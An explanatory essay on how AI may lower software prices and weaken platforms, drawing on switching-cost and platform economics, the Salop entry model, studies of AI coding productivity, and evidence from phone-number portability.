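# How AI could make software cheaper for consumers and weaken platforms

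## Why software and platforms can charge more than they cost to run

AI could lower what people pay for software in three ways. It makes programs cheaper to write, it can do some of the work of switching suppliers, and the AI models that companies build into their products keep getting cheaper to run for a given level of ability. AI could also weaken platforms, which are businesses that let two or more distinct groups deal with each other, as a ride-hailing app does for riders and drivers. A platform earns its fee by bringing the groups together, and AI can now do some of the work that one of the groups used to do.

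Whether consumers gain from these changes depends on why software companies and platforms can charge more than their running costs. The first question is whether AI removes the protections that software sellers have against competitors. The second is what remains of a platform when AI does the work of one side. Most of the economics needed to answer both questions is older than the current AI industry.

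### Expensive to write, cheap to serve

A fixed cost does not depend on the number of customers. Writing a program is a fixed cost, because the programmers' pay is the same whether ten people or ten million use it. A marginal cost is the cost of serving one more customer or handling one more use. For software it is small, because another account needs only a little storage, computing and support. The economist Hal Varian, in *High-Technology Industries and Market Structure*, called this cost structure "the baseline case" for information goods, although it is rare among physical ones. Computer chips come close, since a factory can cost several billion dollars and one more chip costs a few dollars.

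Take a program that costs $12 million a year to write and maintain, plus $2 a month for each subscriber. If F is the yearly fixed cost, N the number of subscribers and c the monthly marginal cost, then the average cost per subscriber per month is

F / (12 × N) + c

With 100,000 subscribers this comes to $10 + $2 = $12. With a million subscribers it comes to $1 + $2 = $3. The markup, which is the price minus the marginal cost, has to cover the first term. A seller that charged only the marginal cost of $2 would lose the whole $12 million every year, however many subscribers it had. Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Aggregation and Disaggregation of Information Goods*, made the same point about digital goods in general, arguing that setting price equal to marginal cost does not make sense when perfect copies cost almost nothing. Some markup is therefore normal for a software business and does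 not by itself show that customers are getting a bad deal.

Adobe, the large and profitable maker of Photoshop and Acrobat, had revenue of $23.8 billion in fiscal 2025, according to its annual report. It spent $2.6 billion on delivering its products to customers, which the accounts call the cost of revenue. Adobe's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report to May 29, 2026, shows nearly the same split.

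| Out of each $100 of Adobe's revenue | Fiscal 2025 | Quarter to May 29, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivering the products (cost of revenue) | $10.7 | $10.8 |
| Research and development | $18.1 | $18.1 |
| Sales and marketing | $27.3 | $28.5 |
| Administration | $6.6 | $8.3 |
| Amortization of intangibles | $0.7 | $0.6 |
| Operating profit | $36.6 | $33.8 |

Cost of revenue only roughly approximates marginal cost. It includes some pay and accounting charges that would not rise with one more subscriber, and it leaves out some costs that do rise with each sale, such as commissions, which are counted under sales and marketing. But the gap between about $11 in cost and $100 in revenue is too wide for these accounting differences to explain. Adobe also spends about 50% more on selling its software than on developing it. Cheaper programming would mainly affect the $18 spent on research and development,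 and only part of that, because it also covers the cost of training AI models.

AI also raises the marginal cost. Each request to an AI feature uses computing power, and Adobe includes that expense in its cost of revenue. In the quarter to May 2026, its cost of subscription revenue was 16 percent higher than a year earlier, while subscription revenue rose 14 percent, so Adobe's cost structure has changed only slightly so far. *Measurement of "Computer Software and Accessories" Inflation*, a Federal Reserve staff note by Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026), explains that many sellers include AI tools in a flat subscription and absorb the computing cost, and that they may raise the subscription price to protect their margins as customers use the tools more.

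### What keeps the price above the cost

Suppose a subscriber to the $2 program would pay up to $30 a month for it. Any price between $2 and $30 leaves both the subscriber and the seller better off than no sale. Competition, rather than the program's cost, determines where in that range the price settles. If a rival sold an identical program and customers could switch freely, each seller would profit from undercutting the other until the price was close to $2. Neither would then recover the cost of writing the program. Without a rival, the price would be much closer to $30.

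Halving the $12 million fixed cost would not by itself lower the price, because the price that earns the most from a given set of customers doesn't depend on what the program cost to write. A lower fixed cost helps buyers when it allows another seller to enter or keeps a struggling one in business.

Commoditisation is the process by which buyers come to see rival products as interchangeable, so that sellers compete mainly on price. *Toward an understanding of industry commoditization* (Reimann, Schilke and Thomas, 2010) describes four features of it: products become more alike, customers become more sensitive to price, switching costs fall, and the industry becomes more stable. Software has mostly avoided commoditisation because of differences between products, switching costs and network effects.

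Differences between products are the most familiar of these protections. A photo editor with a better tool for removing backgrounds can cost more than its rivals by as much as the better tool is worth to the buyer. Sellers also create differences by combining products. A company that sells a word processor and a spreadsheet as one office suite makes it hard for a newcomer to sell only a spreadsheet, because many of the best customers already own one. Varian gives the example of Sun Microsystems, which had to offer a whole suite, StarOffice, to challenge Microsoft Office, and priced it at zero.

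A switching cost is everything a customer must spend or give up to move to another supplier, including time and risk. Klemperer (2005), in *Network Effects and Switching Costs*, traces it to any investment in one seller that a customer would have to repeat with the next. Learning a program is such an investment, and so is the paperwork of opening a bank account. A household that moves from Windows to Linux, a free operating system, must convert files, replace programs and spend many hours learning. For a company, the switching cost can far exceed the price of the software. Varian cites a study of enterprise resource planning systems, the programs that large companies use to run their accounts, stock and staffing. The total cost of installing one, including new infrastructure, consultants and retraining, was eleven times its purchase price. A company that changed supplier could expect to pay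 much of that again.

When the switching cost exceeds the gain from leaving, the customer is locked in. The seller can then raise the price somewhat without losing the customer, though sellers that foresee this often compete hard for new customers with low opening prices. How much of the later markup customers get back through those low prices is a question for the formal theory of switching costs.

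Network effects are the remaining protection. A product has a network effect when its value to one user depends on how many other people use it. The simplest kind works within a single group, such as the users of a messaging app. An app is worth little to someone whose friends all use another one, even if it is faster, safer and free. Word processors have a milder network effect, since people who use the most common program can exchange files easily and find help nearby. Products in such markets tend to need a critical mass of users, above which they attract more and below which they lose the ones they have. Expectations also matter a great deal. Klemperer concludes that if everyone believes a leading firm could win back any customers it lost, everyone may rationally stay with it, even if it never offers its best quality or a low price.

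Switching costs and network effects both make it harder for customers to leave. According to Farrell and Klemperer's *Co-ordination and Lock-in*, a switching cost gives the seller power over a buyer who has already bought, while a network effect extends that power to others. For example, when one person chooses a messaging app, that app becomes more attractive to their friends. An AI tool that converts files and retrains staff might therefore lower a company's switching cost but do nothing to bring a user's friends to a new app.

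None of these protections is permanent. WordStar and WordPerfect once dominated word processing, and VisiCalc and Lotus dominated spreadsheets, but all of them lost their markets while those markets were growing quickly. Varian lists other pressures that hold prices down even where one seller is far ahead. Old versions of a program compete with the new one, because customers who are content with what they have need a reason to upgrade. Makers of complementary products, such as the computers that run the program, want it to be cheap. Varian still presumes that prices in these industries will usually exceed marginal cost.

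### Platforms and their sides

Riders open a ride-hailing app because there are drivers nearby, and the drivers are there because of the riders. This is a cross-side network effect, in which members of one group gain when the other group on the platform grows. More drivers shorten waits, which attracts more riders, who in turn attract more drivers. Peitz (2024), in *The Economic Theory of Two-Sided Platforms*, points out that many businesses have both cross-side and within-group network effects. In an app store, users gain from having more developers (a cross-side effect) and from other users' ratings (a within-group effect).

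Cross-side effects explain how a platform can charge far more than it costs to run. Matching one more rider with one more driver takes very little computing, but each side is paying for access to the other. A newcomer with equally good software cannot offer that access until it has persuaded both groups to join, and neither has much reason to join before the other. Jullien, Pavan and Rysman (2021) observe in *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects* that platforms with strong network effects and low marginal costs can grow enormous and eventually dominate their markets.

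This advantage is weaker where people use several competing platforms at the same time, which economists call multi-homing. For example, a new ride-hailing app can recruit drivers without asking them to give up the app they already use. The effect also depends on which side of the market multi-homes. If drivers used several apps and each rider used only one, drivers could reach a rider only through that rider's app. The apps would then compete hard for riders, perhaps with fares below cost, and could charge drivers a high price for access to them.

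Pierre Azoulay, who teaches platform strategy at MIT, says in MIT Sloan Executive Education's *Key Takeaways from: When AI Agents Join the Platform* that "if you can't name the sides, you're probably not a platform." The answer can change over the life of a company. Jullien and colleagues compare a marketplace where merchants sell their own goods with a business that buys the same goods wholesale and resells them. The marketplace's merchants care how many shoppers come, but the reseller's suppliers receive the wholesale price regardless, so the reseller is an ordinary one-sided seller. Most large companies fall somewhere between the two. Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells its own brands. Microsoft depends on outside computer makers for Windows, but it makes the Xbox console itself, so it has one fewer group to attract.

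AI gives companies a new way to move along this scale. A ride-hailing company that owned a fleet of driverless cars would not need to recruit drivers, so the loop between riders and drivers would disappear. A rival could then enter the market by buying cars instead of winning over thousands of drivers. But buying a fleet is expensive, and the company with the most cars might end up as well protected from rivals as the company with the most drivers used to be.

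### Who gains when a price falls

Consumer surplus is the most that buyers would have paid, minus what they did pay. A user who would pay $30 a month for a program and pays $20 has a surplus of $10. If the price of the same program falls to $12, the surplus rises to $18, and $8 a month moves from the seller to the user. If the marginal cost is $2 a month, the seller and the user share $28 of value both before and after the cut, and the price only determines how they split it.

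A lower price can also create value by attracting new customers. Someone who would pay at most $15 for a subscription does not buy it at $20 but does at $12. That customer gains $3, and the seller earns a $10 markup it would not otherwise have earned.

Sellers can capture surplus from buyers without any change in costs. Varian illustrates this with office software. One buyer would pay $120 for a word processor and $100 for a spreadsheet, and a second buyer would pay the reverse. If the seller charges $100 for each program, it takes in $400 and each buyer keeps a surplus of $20. If it sells the programs only as a $220 suite, it takes in $440 and the buyers keep no surplus. A fall in the cost of making software therefore doesn't guarantee that the people who use it will benefit.

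Households buy little software directly. According to the US spending survey that Barbarino and colleagues cite, the average household spent $27.52 on software and $3.48 on apps, games and ringtones for its devices in 2024. The true figure may be higher. Software makes up only 0.035 percent of the core consumer price index, which excludes food and energy and takes its weights from that survey. A broader software category makes up 1.2 percent of the core index of personal consumption expenditures, the comparable measure from the national accounts, because that index uses what businesses report selling to households. Part of this gap, which is more than thirtyfold, may come from the indexes covering different products, and even 1.2 percent is a small share of household spending.

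Businesses buy much of the rest. In fiscal 2025, 28 percent of subscription revenue from Adobe's two main product lines came from the customer group that includes consumers, which also includes business professionals. Most business software affects households only through the prices of other goods. If a supermarket chain pays less for its stock-management software, shoppers gain only if the chain lowers its prices, which depends on how much competition it faces from other supermarkets.

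## How cheaper programming brings in competitors

An established software company's most profitable price does not depend on what its program cost to write, so cheaper programming helps customers only when it gives someone else a new option. A start-up might now cover its costs in a market that used to be too small for another seller, or a large customer might credibly tell its supplier that it could write the program itself.

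### How many sellers a market can support

Economists often study market entry with a model that Steven Salop published in 1979. The model arranges every possible version of a product, such as a photo editor, around a circle one unit long. M buyers are spaced evenly around the circle, each at their favorite version, and so are n sellers. A buyer who settles for another version loses t dollars a year per unit of distance to it, so a high t means that buyers care a lot about the differences between products. Each seller pays a fixed cost of F a year, plus the same small marginal cost for every customer.

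A seller competes with its two neighbours, each 1/n away. If the neighbours charge p and the seller charges q, a buyer at distance x finds the two offers equally good when

q + t × x = p + t × (1/n − x)

The seller gets every buyer within that distance on either side, or M × (1/n + (p − q)/t) customers in all. If it lowers q by $1, it gains M/t customers and earns the markup on each, but it earns $1 less on each of the M/n customers it already had. The gain equals the loss when the markup is t/n.

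F does not appear in that result. With t = $100 and 10 sellers, the markup is $10 a year whether the program cost a million dollars to write or nothing. F matters because it limits the number of sellers. Each one earns t/n from M/n customers, or tM/n² a year before fixed costs, and new sellers keep arriving until that sum only just covers F. This gives

n = √(tM/F) and markup = √(tF/M)

Suppose there are a million buyers and F is $1 million. The market then supports 10 sellers, each with 100,000 customers and a $10 markup. If AI cuts F to $250,000, prices don't change at first, and each seller makes a profit of $750,000 a year. That profit attracts new sellers until there are 20, each with 50,000 customers and a $5 markup. Buyers also find products closer to what they wanted, which is worth another $1.25 a year to the average buyer. Because the markup varies with the square root of F, fixed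 costs have to fall by three quarters for the markup to halve.

In the model, each newcomer immediately gets an equal share of the buyers, and no buyer hesitates to switch. This makes entry easier than in real software markets, where switching costs and network effects would slow or stop it.

### When products also become more alike

AI may lower t as well as F, because companies that build with the same AI models may end up with similar designs, and a rival may be able to copy a popular feature in days. If t falls to $25 while F is $250,000, the market supports 10 sellers again, with a markup of $2.50. Buyers pay less, but half of the 20 sellers have to leave, because people who see little difference between products won't pay enough to keep 20 sellers in business.

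| Case | t | F | Sellers | Markup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 | $1 million | 10 | $10 |
| Cheaper programming | $100 | $250,000 | 20 | $5 |
| Cheaper programming, more similar products | $25 | $250,000 | 10 | $2.50 |
| More similar products, higher fixed cost | $25 | $1.56 million | 4 | $6.25 |

The last row resembles the model in *AI as a Centripetal Technology* (Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues, 2025). The paper models two sellers and assumes that as AI improves, buyers see less difference between products (t falls), departing from a common template becomes more expensive relative to following it (k rises), marginal cost falls, and the fixed cost of access to AI (F) rises. The markup is t²/k and each seller's yearly profit is t²/(4k) − F, so both shrink as AI improves. At some level of AI ability, two sellers can no longer both cover their costs.

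The authors conclude that AI can lower prices while making entry harder, as long as at least two sellers remain. Their price formula does not cover a market where only one seller is left and could charge far more. When they extend the model to many sellers on a circle, the number of sellers falls as AI improves.

The result depends on the assumptions that AI makes products more alike and that fixed costs rise. The evidence cited for the first comes mostly from writing and design. For example, when Italy banned ChatGPT in April 2023, restaurants' social media posts became 2 to 15 percent less similar, depending on the measure. Software may be different, since a program can share a template's look and still do something new. The second assumption is plausible for companies that train their own models. For a company that only uses AI to write code, fixed costs rise only if the tools cost more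 than they save.

### How much more software developers finish

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures the effect of AI tools on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code while the developer supervises; and autonomous agents, which take on a whole task and return the result. The researchers used public records and Microsoft's internal data to work out when each developer first used a tool.

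They then ran a matched event study, pairing each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active on the same date one year earlier and comparing how their output changed over the next 30 weeks. Using the previous year for comparison avoids developers who were already using AI privately. Matching on activity matters because people often try new tools when they are busy, which could make any tool appear to raise output. As a check, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. GitHub Pro, a paid account, had no lasting effect on coding activity. Adopting Docker, which packages programs so that they run on any machine, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23 percent. Busy adopters could therefore explain part of the AI effect, but much less than all of it.

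The gains shrink at each step from code to finished product. A commit is a saved set of changes, a pull request is a proposal to merge changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users. The table gives the percentage increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228 | 741 | 658 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 |
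| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 |
| Pull requests | 11 | 65 | 72 |
| Projects worked on | 14 | 26 | 14 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | not measured |

The three figures in circulation for releases all come from the last row. Autocomplete raised releases by 10 percent and interactive agents by 20 percent. The 30 percent in the paper's abstract is the sum of the two. *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood's summary from MIT's business school, presents it as the gain over developers who did not use AI. No single group of developers recorded that gain, because the 10 percent comes from people who took up autocomplete in 2022 and the 20 percent from people who took up agents in 2025.

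The abstract also compares the 30 percent with a 180 percent gain in commits. The 180 percent is also a sum, but it includes autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. A fairer comparison leaves them out, which lowers the gain in commits to about 140 percent. The 20 percent also combines tools with very different results. Releases rose 29 percent among users of Anthropic's Claude Code and hardly at all among users of OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's interactive agent, though the margins of error are wide.

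To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues treat each stage as a combination of the previous stage's output and human work, such as reviewing and deciding. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can stand in for the other. At 1 or above, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of reviewers. Close to zero, extra code is useless without more review. The authors estimate 0.25. They also estimate that a small increase in one stage's output passes on about 75 percent of its size to the next. Together these mean that when the output of one stage grows by a factor G, the output of the next grows by a factor of

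(0.75 × G^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. With that increase, the formula gives 54 percent more files, 30 percent more commits and, three stages later, 9 percent more releases, compared with measured increases of 51, 36 and 10 percent. Even unlimited code would raise output at the stage right after coding by only 59 percent.

The formula was fitted only to autocomplete, the oldest of the tools. Agents did better than it predicts at several middle stages because they also help prepare commits and pull requests. The limit on output can therefore move as AI takes over more of the later work. The study covers people who adopted tools before the end of 2025, and coding agents have improved a lot since then.

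In the Salop model, if developers finish 30 percent more releases for the same pay, the fixed cost of each release falls by 23 percent, and the $10 markup in the example drops to $8.77. If releases had grown by a factor of 2.8, as commits did, the markup would drop to about $6. Both are rough estimates that leave out the price of the AI tools and any change in quality.

### What the gains cost one company

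*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were each submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2, a factor of 2.09. After removing changes that affected everyone at the company in the same month, the paper estimates that AI increased pull requests by a factor of 1.46. Only about 12 percent of that gain came when developers first started using the tools, and the rest built up with use.

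Developers chose when to start using AI tools, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and some other methods gave smaller estimates. The company also did not limit spending on the tools. The paper therefore treats its figures as an upper bound for the industry.

The gain was 44 percent in code projects that the company had started since 2022. In older projects it was 12 percent, too small to distinguish from zero. This difference could help newcomers, which have no old code to maintain. But the newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not fully explain it.

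Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. The later figure is about $10,000 a year, which adds noticeably to fixed costs but is far less than a developer's pay. That gap casts doubt on the assumption that AI raises total fixed costs, at least for companies that write ordinary software. Checking code is another cost. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but some faults take longer than a few months to appear.

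### More apps without more users

A new seller has to find its customers, though in the Salop model it gets its share of them at once. Demirer and colleagues counted the new products in four app marketplaces. In three of them, they also measured how much people used each month's new products during the products' first three months.

Apple's App Store added between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month before 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000. On Google's Play Store, new apps recovered after a long decline, from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000. SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, had no such increase.

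Use of new apps and extensions did not also increase. Total ratings of new Apple apps and total downloads of new Android apps stayed roughly level from 2024 to 2025, while downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than 10 ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent.

The paper gives two possible explanations. The additional apps may be worse, or people may have no time to discover them. Either way, an app that nobody uses puts little pressure on an established seller's price. Every seller in Salop's model has customers, and the number of sellers like that has grown much more slowly than the number of products. However, the paper has barely a year of data on products from the agent era, and good products sometimes take longer than three months to catch on. It also has no data on software that companies buy from sales teams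 or write for themselves.

### Free copies of Photoshop and Office

A copy of a well-known program is easier to introduce than a new kind of program, because people already know what it is for. In October 2026, a suite of free programs called ArtCraft attracted wide attention. Its developer, Brandon Thomas, reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to help recreate seven of Adobe's creative programs (Guadamuz, 2026, *Recreating Adobe*). Within days, ArtCraft was expanding into programs similar to Microsoft Office (Harper, 2026, *AI Developer Behind Free Photoshop Clones Now Takes On Microsoft Office*).

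Copyright protects a program's code, but it generally leaves others free to write their own code that does the same job. In a 2012 case about the statistics program SAS, the European Union's highest court ruled that copyright did not cover the program's functions, its programming language or the format of its data files. The ArtCraft project calls its programs clean-room reimplementations, meaning that they rely on public specifications and on observing how Adobe's software behaves, without copying its code. Its image editor, for instance, uses Adobe's published description of the Photoshop file format.

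Guadamuz points out that it is still unclear how much of the code came from Claude, how much Thomas directed, and whether the clean-room claim is accurate. Using AI also makes such a claim harder to support, because a model may have seen similar code in training, whereas a human team can show that none of its members ever saw the original. A model is less likely to have seen Adobe's private code than the code of open-source programs, which anyone can read. Names, logos and patented features also have separate legal protection.

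Earlier in 2026, a developer used AI to rewrite an open-source project and released the result under a different licence. Walled Culture's *As predicted, it’s happening* describes that case and the new clones as steps towards the end of copyright for all software. That goes too far, since copying someone's code without permission is still illegal. But copyright protects a seller from competition only while rewriting the program is expensive, and AI is making it cheaper.

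Cheap clones would lower both F and t, as makers of PC compatibles once did for computers. TechCentral's *Free Office, free Photoshop* (2026) presents the clones as a threat to the business model of the largest technology companies. Yet Microsoft and Adobe still charge for their programs after decades of competition from free ones, such as the office suite LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Many customers evidently pay for something besides features, such as files that always open correctly or a program their colleagues already know. A free clone also needs someone to maintain it after the publicity fades. AI makes that work cheaper, but it is too early to tell whether volunteers will keep doing it.

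### Building instead of buying

A company can also write its own software instead of buying it. Fear of this contributed to a collapse in the share prices of business software companies, which lost over $2 trillion in value between January 28 and February 13, 2026. *The Wrong Apocalypse* (Pignataro, 2026) traces the collapse to the launch of new plugins for Anthropic's Claude Cowork and to progress in Claude Code.

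Customers who could write their own software can push a seller's price down even if they never do it. Suppose a company pays $150,000 a year for a program, and writing and maintaining its own would cost $300,000 a year. AI reduces that to $75,000. If the company would pay another $40,000 a year to avoid the trouble and risk, the seller can charge at most $115,000. A small firm that pays $5,000 a year for the same program has no such leverage, because building its own would also cost it $75,000 a year. The seller spreads its costs over all its customers, and AI lowers those costs too. Building therefore makes most sense for large customers and for companies that need only a small part of the program they are buying.

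Most of the cost comes after the first version works. Someone has to fix security holes and adapt the program when tax rules change or when another system it depends on is updated. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI helped least with old code, and every home-made program eventually becomes old code. A company that writes its own software is also responsible for its failures. A contract with a supplier often includes some compensation for outages or lost data, but nobody else is accountable when a company's own payroll program pays people the wrong amount.

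Andrea Pignataro, who founded the financial software company ION and so has an interest in the outcome, makes a different objection. He argues that business software is mainly a way to coordinate people who have different information, aims and authority. An AI agent that can write a task tracker has not reproduced the shared habits that make one useful across a large organisation. He compares this to a consulting firm keeping its PowerPoint templates however clever its new analysts are, because clients expect the templates and partners can review them quickly.

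The comparison supports only part of his conclusion. The templates are valuable because everyone at the firm uses the same ones, and that would still be true if they ran in a cheaper program. Coordination makes it expensive for an organisation to change its software, but that does not mean only the present supplier could provide the coordination. It also gives the supplier little protection against rivals when a new company chooses its first system. Pignataro accepts some of this. He expects AI to replace tools that need little coordination, such as those for data analysis, document generation and simple customer databases, and he notes that small teams already build their own. He expects software at the centre of a large organisation to take years or decades to change, though he admits that companies under competitive pressure might move faster.

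### When rivals spend the savings

The Salop model treats the fixed cost as given, but sellers choose part of it. The economist John Sutton drew attention to this in 1991 with his work on endogenous sunk costs, which are fixed investments whose size depends on competition between sellers. In Turegeldinova and colleagues' summary, growing demand need not fill a market with small sellers if firms can invest in better products. A few firms make the large investments, and the cost of keeping up deters the rest.

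The same reasoning applies when programming gets cheaper. A company that saves money on programming its photo editor can spend the savings on more features or on advertising. If that wins customers from its rivals, they have to do the same, and the total cost of competing may return to its original level.

Suppose the $1 million fixed cost in the Salop example is split between marketing and development in the same proportions as Adobe's spending, with about $400,000 going to programming. Cutting the programming bill by three quarters lowers F only to $700,000. The market then supports 12 sellers instead of 10, and the markup falls from $10 to $8.37. If every seller spends the saving on marketing, F returns to $1 million and the markup to $10.

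Customers may still gain if the money goes into improving the product, since they get a better program at the old price. They gain much less from advertising that only moves them from one similar program to another. The large number of new apps could shift spending toward advertising, because an app that is cheap to write still has to compete for attention with a hundred thousand others released the same month.

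## How switching costs keep prices up, and which of them AI lowers

A cheaper rival puts pressure on an established seller only if customers would switch to it. The seller can charge existing customers extra as long as the extra is less than their cost of switching. If AI does some of the work of switching, sellers will probably have to reduce that extra charge.

### The most a supplier can charge

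Let r be a rival's monthly price, S the one-off cost of moving to it, and T the number of months over which the customer spreads that cost. If the two products are equally good, the customer stays as long as the present supplier charges no more than

r + S/T

Suppose a rival charges $20 a month for each user and moving to it costs $360 a user. Spread over 36 months, the cost of moving is $10 a month, so the present supplier can charge up to $30. If AI cuts the cost of moving to $90, that limit drops to $22.50. A company with 1,000 users could then save up to $90,000 a year without moving, as long as its supplier believed it might move.

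How much extra a supplier can charge depends on how long the customer will need the program, as well as on the cost of switching. A customer who needs it for only one more year would pay up to $50 a month before switching. For a customer who will need it indefinitely, the supplier can add only the interest on the $360 switching cost, or about $3.56 a month at a monthly rate of 1 percent. Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi (2006), in a draft of *Do Switching Costs Make Markets Less Competitive?*, derive this limit for identical products. If the supplier charged more, a rival could pay the customer to switch and still make a profit over time.

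### Low prices first, high prices later

Low opening prices can make up for the high prices that locked-in customers pay later. Klemperer developed much of this theory, and Farrell and Klemperer (2006) give its simplest version. In it, two identical sellers compete for one customer over two periods. Serving the customer costs the seller c in each period, switching sellers costs the customer s, and neither seller can promise its later price.

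In the second period the rival cannot go below c without losing money, so the seller that already has the customer charges just under c + s and makes a profit of s. In the first period each seller would accept a loss of up to s to be in that position. Competition therefore pushes the first price down to c − s. The customer pays

(c − s) + (c + s) = 2c

which is the same total as with no switching cost at all.

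Suppose a program costs $100 a year to supply to each user and has a switching cost of $40. The user pays $60 in the first year and $140 in the second. If AI reduces the switching cost to $10, the prices become $90 and $110. The total is still $200, so new customers gain nothing. Only customers who had already signed up when AI arrived gain. They paid $60 in the first year and now pay $110 instead of $140, which saves them $30. Their seller lost $40 on each of them in the first year and now recovers only $10 of it.

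In practice, early discounts often don't offset the higher prices customers pay later. Sellers may compete for customers with salespeople and advertising instead of discounts, which does customers little good. They may also focus on their existing customers rather than pursue their rivals'. Buyers who expect a high price later are harder to tempt with a low one now, so sellers have less reason to offer it. Low initial prices followed by high ones also distort what people buy. In Klemperer's example, a printer sells below cost while its ink is expensive, so people buy a better printer than they need and then print too little. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs can push average prices either way but are more likely to raise them.

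Dubé and colleagues challenged that conclusion. In their model, sellers with different products each charge one price at a time to a customer who usually buys the same brand again but sometimes changes. A seller has a reason to raise its price, because a loyal customer will tolerate it, and a reason to lower it, because a new buyer may become loyal. When the switching cost is small, the seller with the loyal customer raises its price slightly and its rival cuts by a similar amount, so these changes roughly cancel out. Both sellers also cut their prices to win future loyalty, so the average price falls. When the switching cost is large, the incentive to charge loyal customers more outweighs the incentive to attract new ones, and the average price rises.

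To see which case was realistic, they estimated switching costs from households' purchases of refrigerated orange juice and margarine. In the draft, their estimates range from 15 to 60 percent of the product's price. In the published version's simulations (2009), prices were as much as 18 percent lower with switching costs than without them. The 18 percent is a prediction from the model, and nobody tested it by removing the switching costs. The result weakens if one seller has a much better product than the others, because its higher price then counts for more in the average.

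Replacing a company's accounting system can cost several times the price of the software, a much larger switching cost than a shopper's attachment to a brand of juice. Business software is therefore probably a case where reducing large switching costs lowers prices, although the same model suggests that going from a small switching cost to none could raise them a little. *Re-examining the Effects of Switching Costs* (Rhodes, 2013) finds that switching costs are more likely to raise prices in the short run than in the long run, which implies that a sudden drop in switching costs would help customers most in the first few years.

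### What happened when phone numbers became portable

The best evidence on how lower switching costs affect prices comes from telephone service. Customers used to lose their number when they changed companies. Regulators in many countries then required companies to let customers keep their numbers, a rule known as number portability, and economists compared prices before and after.

Viard (2007), in *Do switching costs make markets more or less competitive?*, studied American toll-free numbers. Until May 1, 1993, the digits after 800 determined which company carried the call, so a business that left AT&T had to give up the number printed on its advertisements, catalogs and stationery. From that date, businesses could keep their numbers when they switched. Viard collected 219 contracts that AT&T wrote or revised between 1990 and 1994 for large business customers, some with toll-free service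 and some without. The change didn't affect contracts without toll-free service, so their prices indicate what would have happened to prices if numbers had not become portable.

Prices fell by 7.8 percent in contracts with toll-free service and did not change significantly in other contracts. Toll-free calls made up less than a third of the average contract, so Viard estimates that the price of toll-free service itself fell by about 14 percent. Nearly half of the drop came after the regulator announced the change but before it took effect. Prices fell more in larger contracts, which fits the idea that big customers had been the most locked in. The regulator also required AT&T to charge old and new customers the same price, so AT&T could not offer new customers a discount and make up for it by charging existing customers more.

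Mobile numbers became portable later, and prices fell by less. *The Impact of Mobile Number Portability on Price, Competition and Consumer Welfare* (Cho, Ferreira and Telang, 2013) used data from 47 mobile companies in Europe. *Reducing Switching Costs to Promote Competition* (Chen, Syed Shah and Zhu, 2025) and *The economic impact of wireless number portability* (Park, 2011) both looked at the United States, where mobile portability began in November 2003.

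| Study | Market | Change in price |
|---|---|---|
| Viard | US toll-free numbers | about −14% |
| Cho and colleagues | Mobile service in 15 EU countries | at least −4.15% |
| Chen and colleagues | US mobile plans | −5.4% |
| Park | US mobile plans, by number of minutes included | −1.0% (few), −4.8% (medium), −6.8% (many) |

The American mobile results are less certain than Viard's. Every US market changed at the same time, so Chen and colleagues had no unaffected group for comparison, and something else may have caused part of the fall in prices. Their data also suggest that some customers moved to better service, a gain that prices do not measure. Verizon, which had the best service quality, and AT&T, which had the worst, cut prices by almost the same percentage, but Verizon's average market share then rose by 1.3 percentage points while AT&T's fell by 4.2. Some customers had apparently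 been putting up with poor service to keep their number.

*Measuring the effects of mobile number portability on service prices* (Lyons, 2010) compared 30 countries and found that portability lowered prices only where the rules required companies to transfer a number within five days, and that prices there took about a year to fall. In Britain the transfer originally took 25 days on average, and only 12 percent of households that changed company kept their number. When the average dropped to five days, the share rose to about 18 percent for households and 80 percent for businesses. Lyons also cites a study of South Korea, where portability reduced the average switching cost by more than 35 percent but had no obvious effect on prices, which were already falling by about 7 percent a year.

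This suggests that cheap file conversion won't lower software prices much if the rest of the move still takes months. The law also required a customer's old phone company to cooperate with number portability, whereas an AI tool cannot compel a software supplier to cooperate.

### What AI can do about each cost of moving

A company that changes its software has to find and test an alternative, move its data, and rewrite its integrations, the code that connects the program to its other systems. It also has to retrain its staff, get out of its old contract, and satisfy its auditors or regulators, and it risks the new system failing.

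AI is best suited to moving data and rewriting integrations. A model can read the old format and the new one, write the code that converts between them, and test the result. The best measurements come from large companies that used AI to update their own systems. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a project to lengthen the identification numbers in Google's databases, which would otherwise have run out. One such migration had taken about two years by hand. With AI, three developers carried out 39 migrations in twelve months. AI wrote 74 percent of the 595 code changes, and the developers estimated that the work took half as long as before, though nobody timed a comparison group.

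The estimate covers more than writing code. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) reports that Google set a similar standard for its other AI migrations, counting a project as successful if AI saves at least half of the total time, including the time spent finding the code to change, reviewing the changes and putting them into use.

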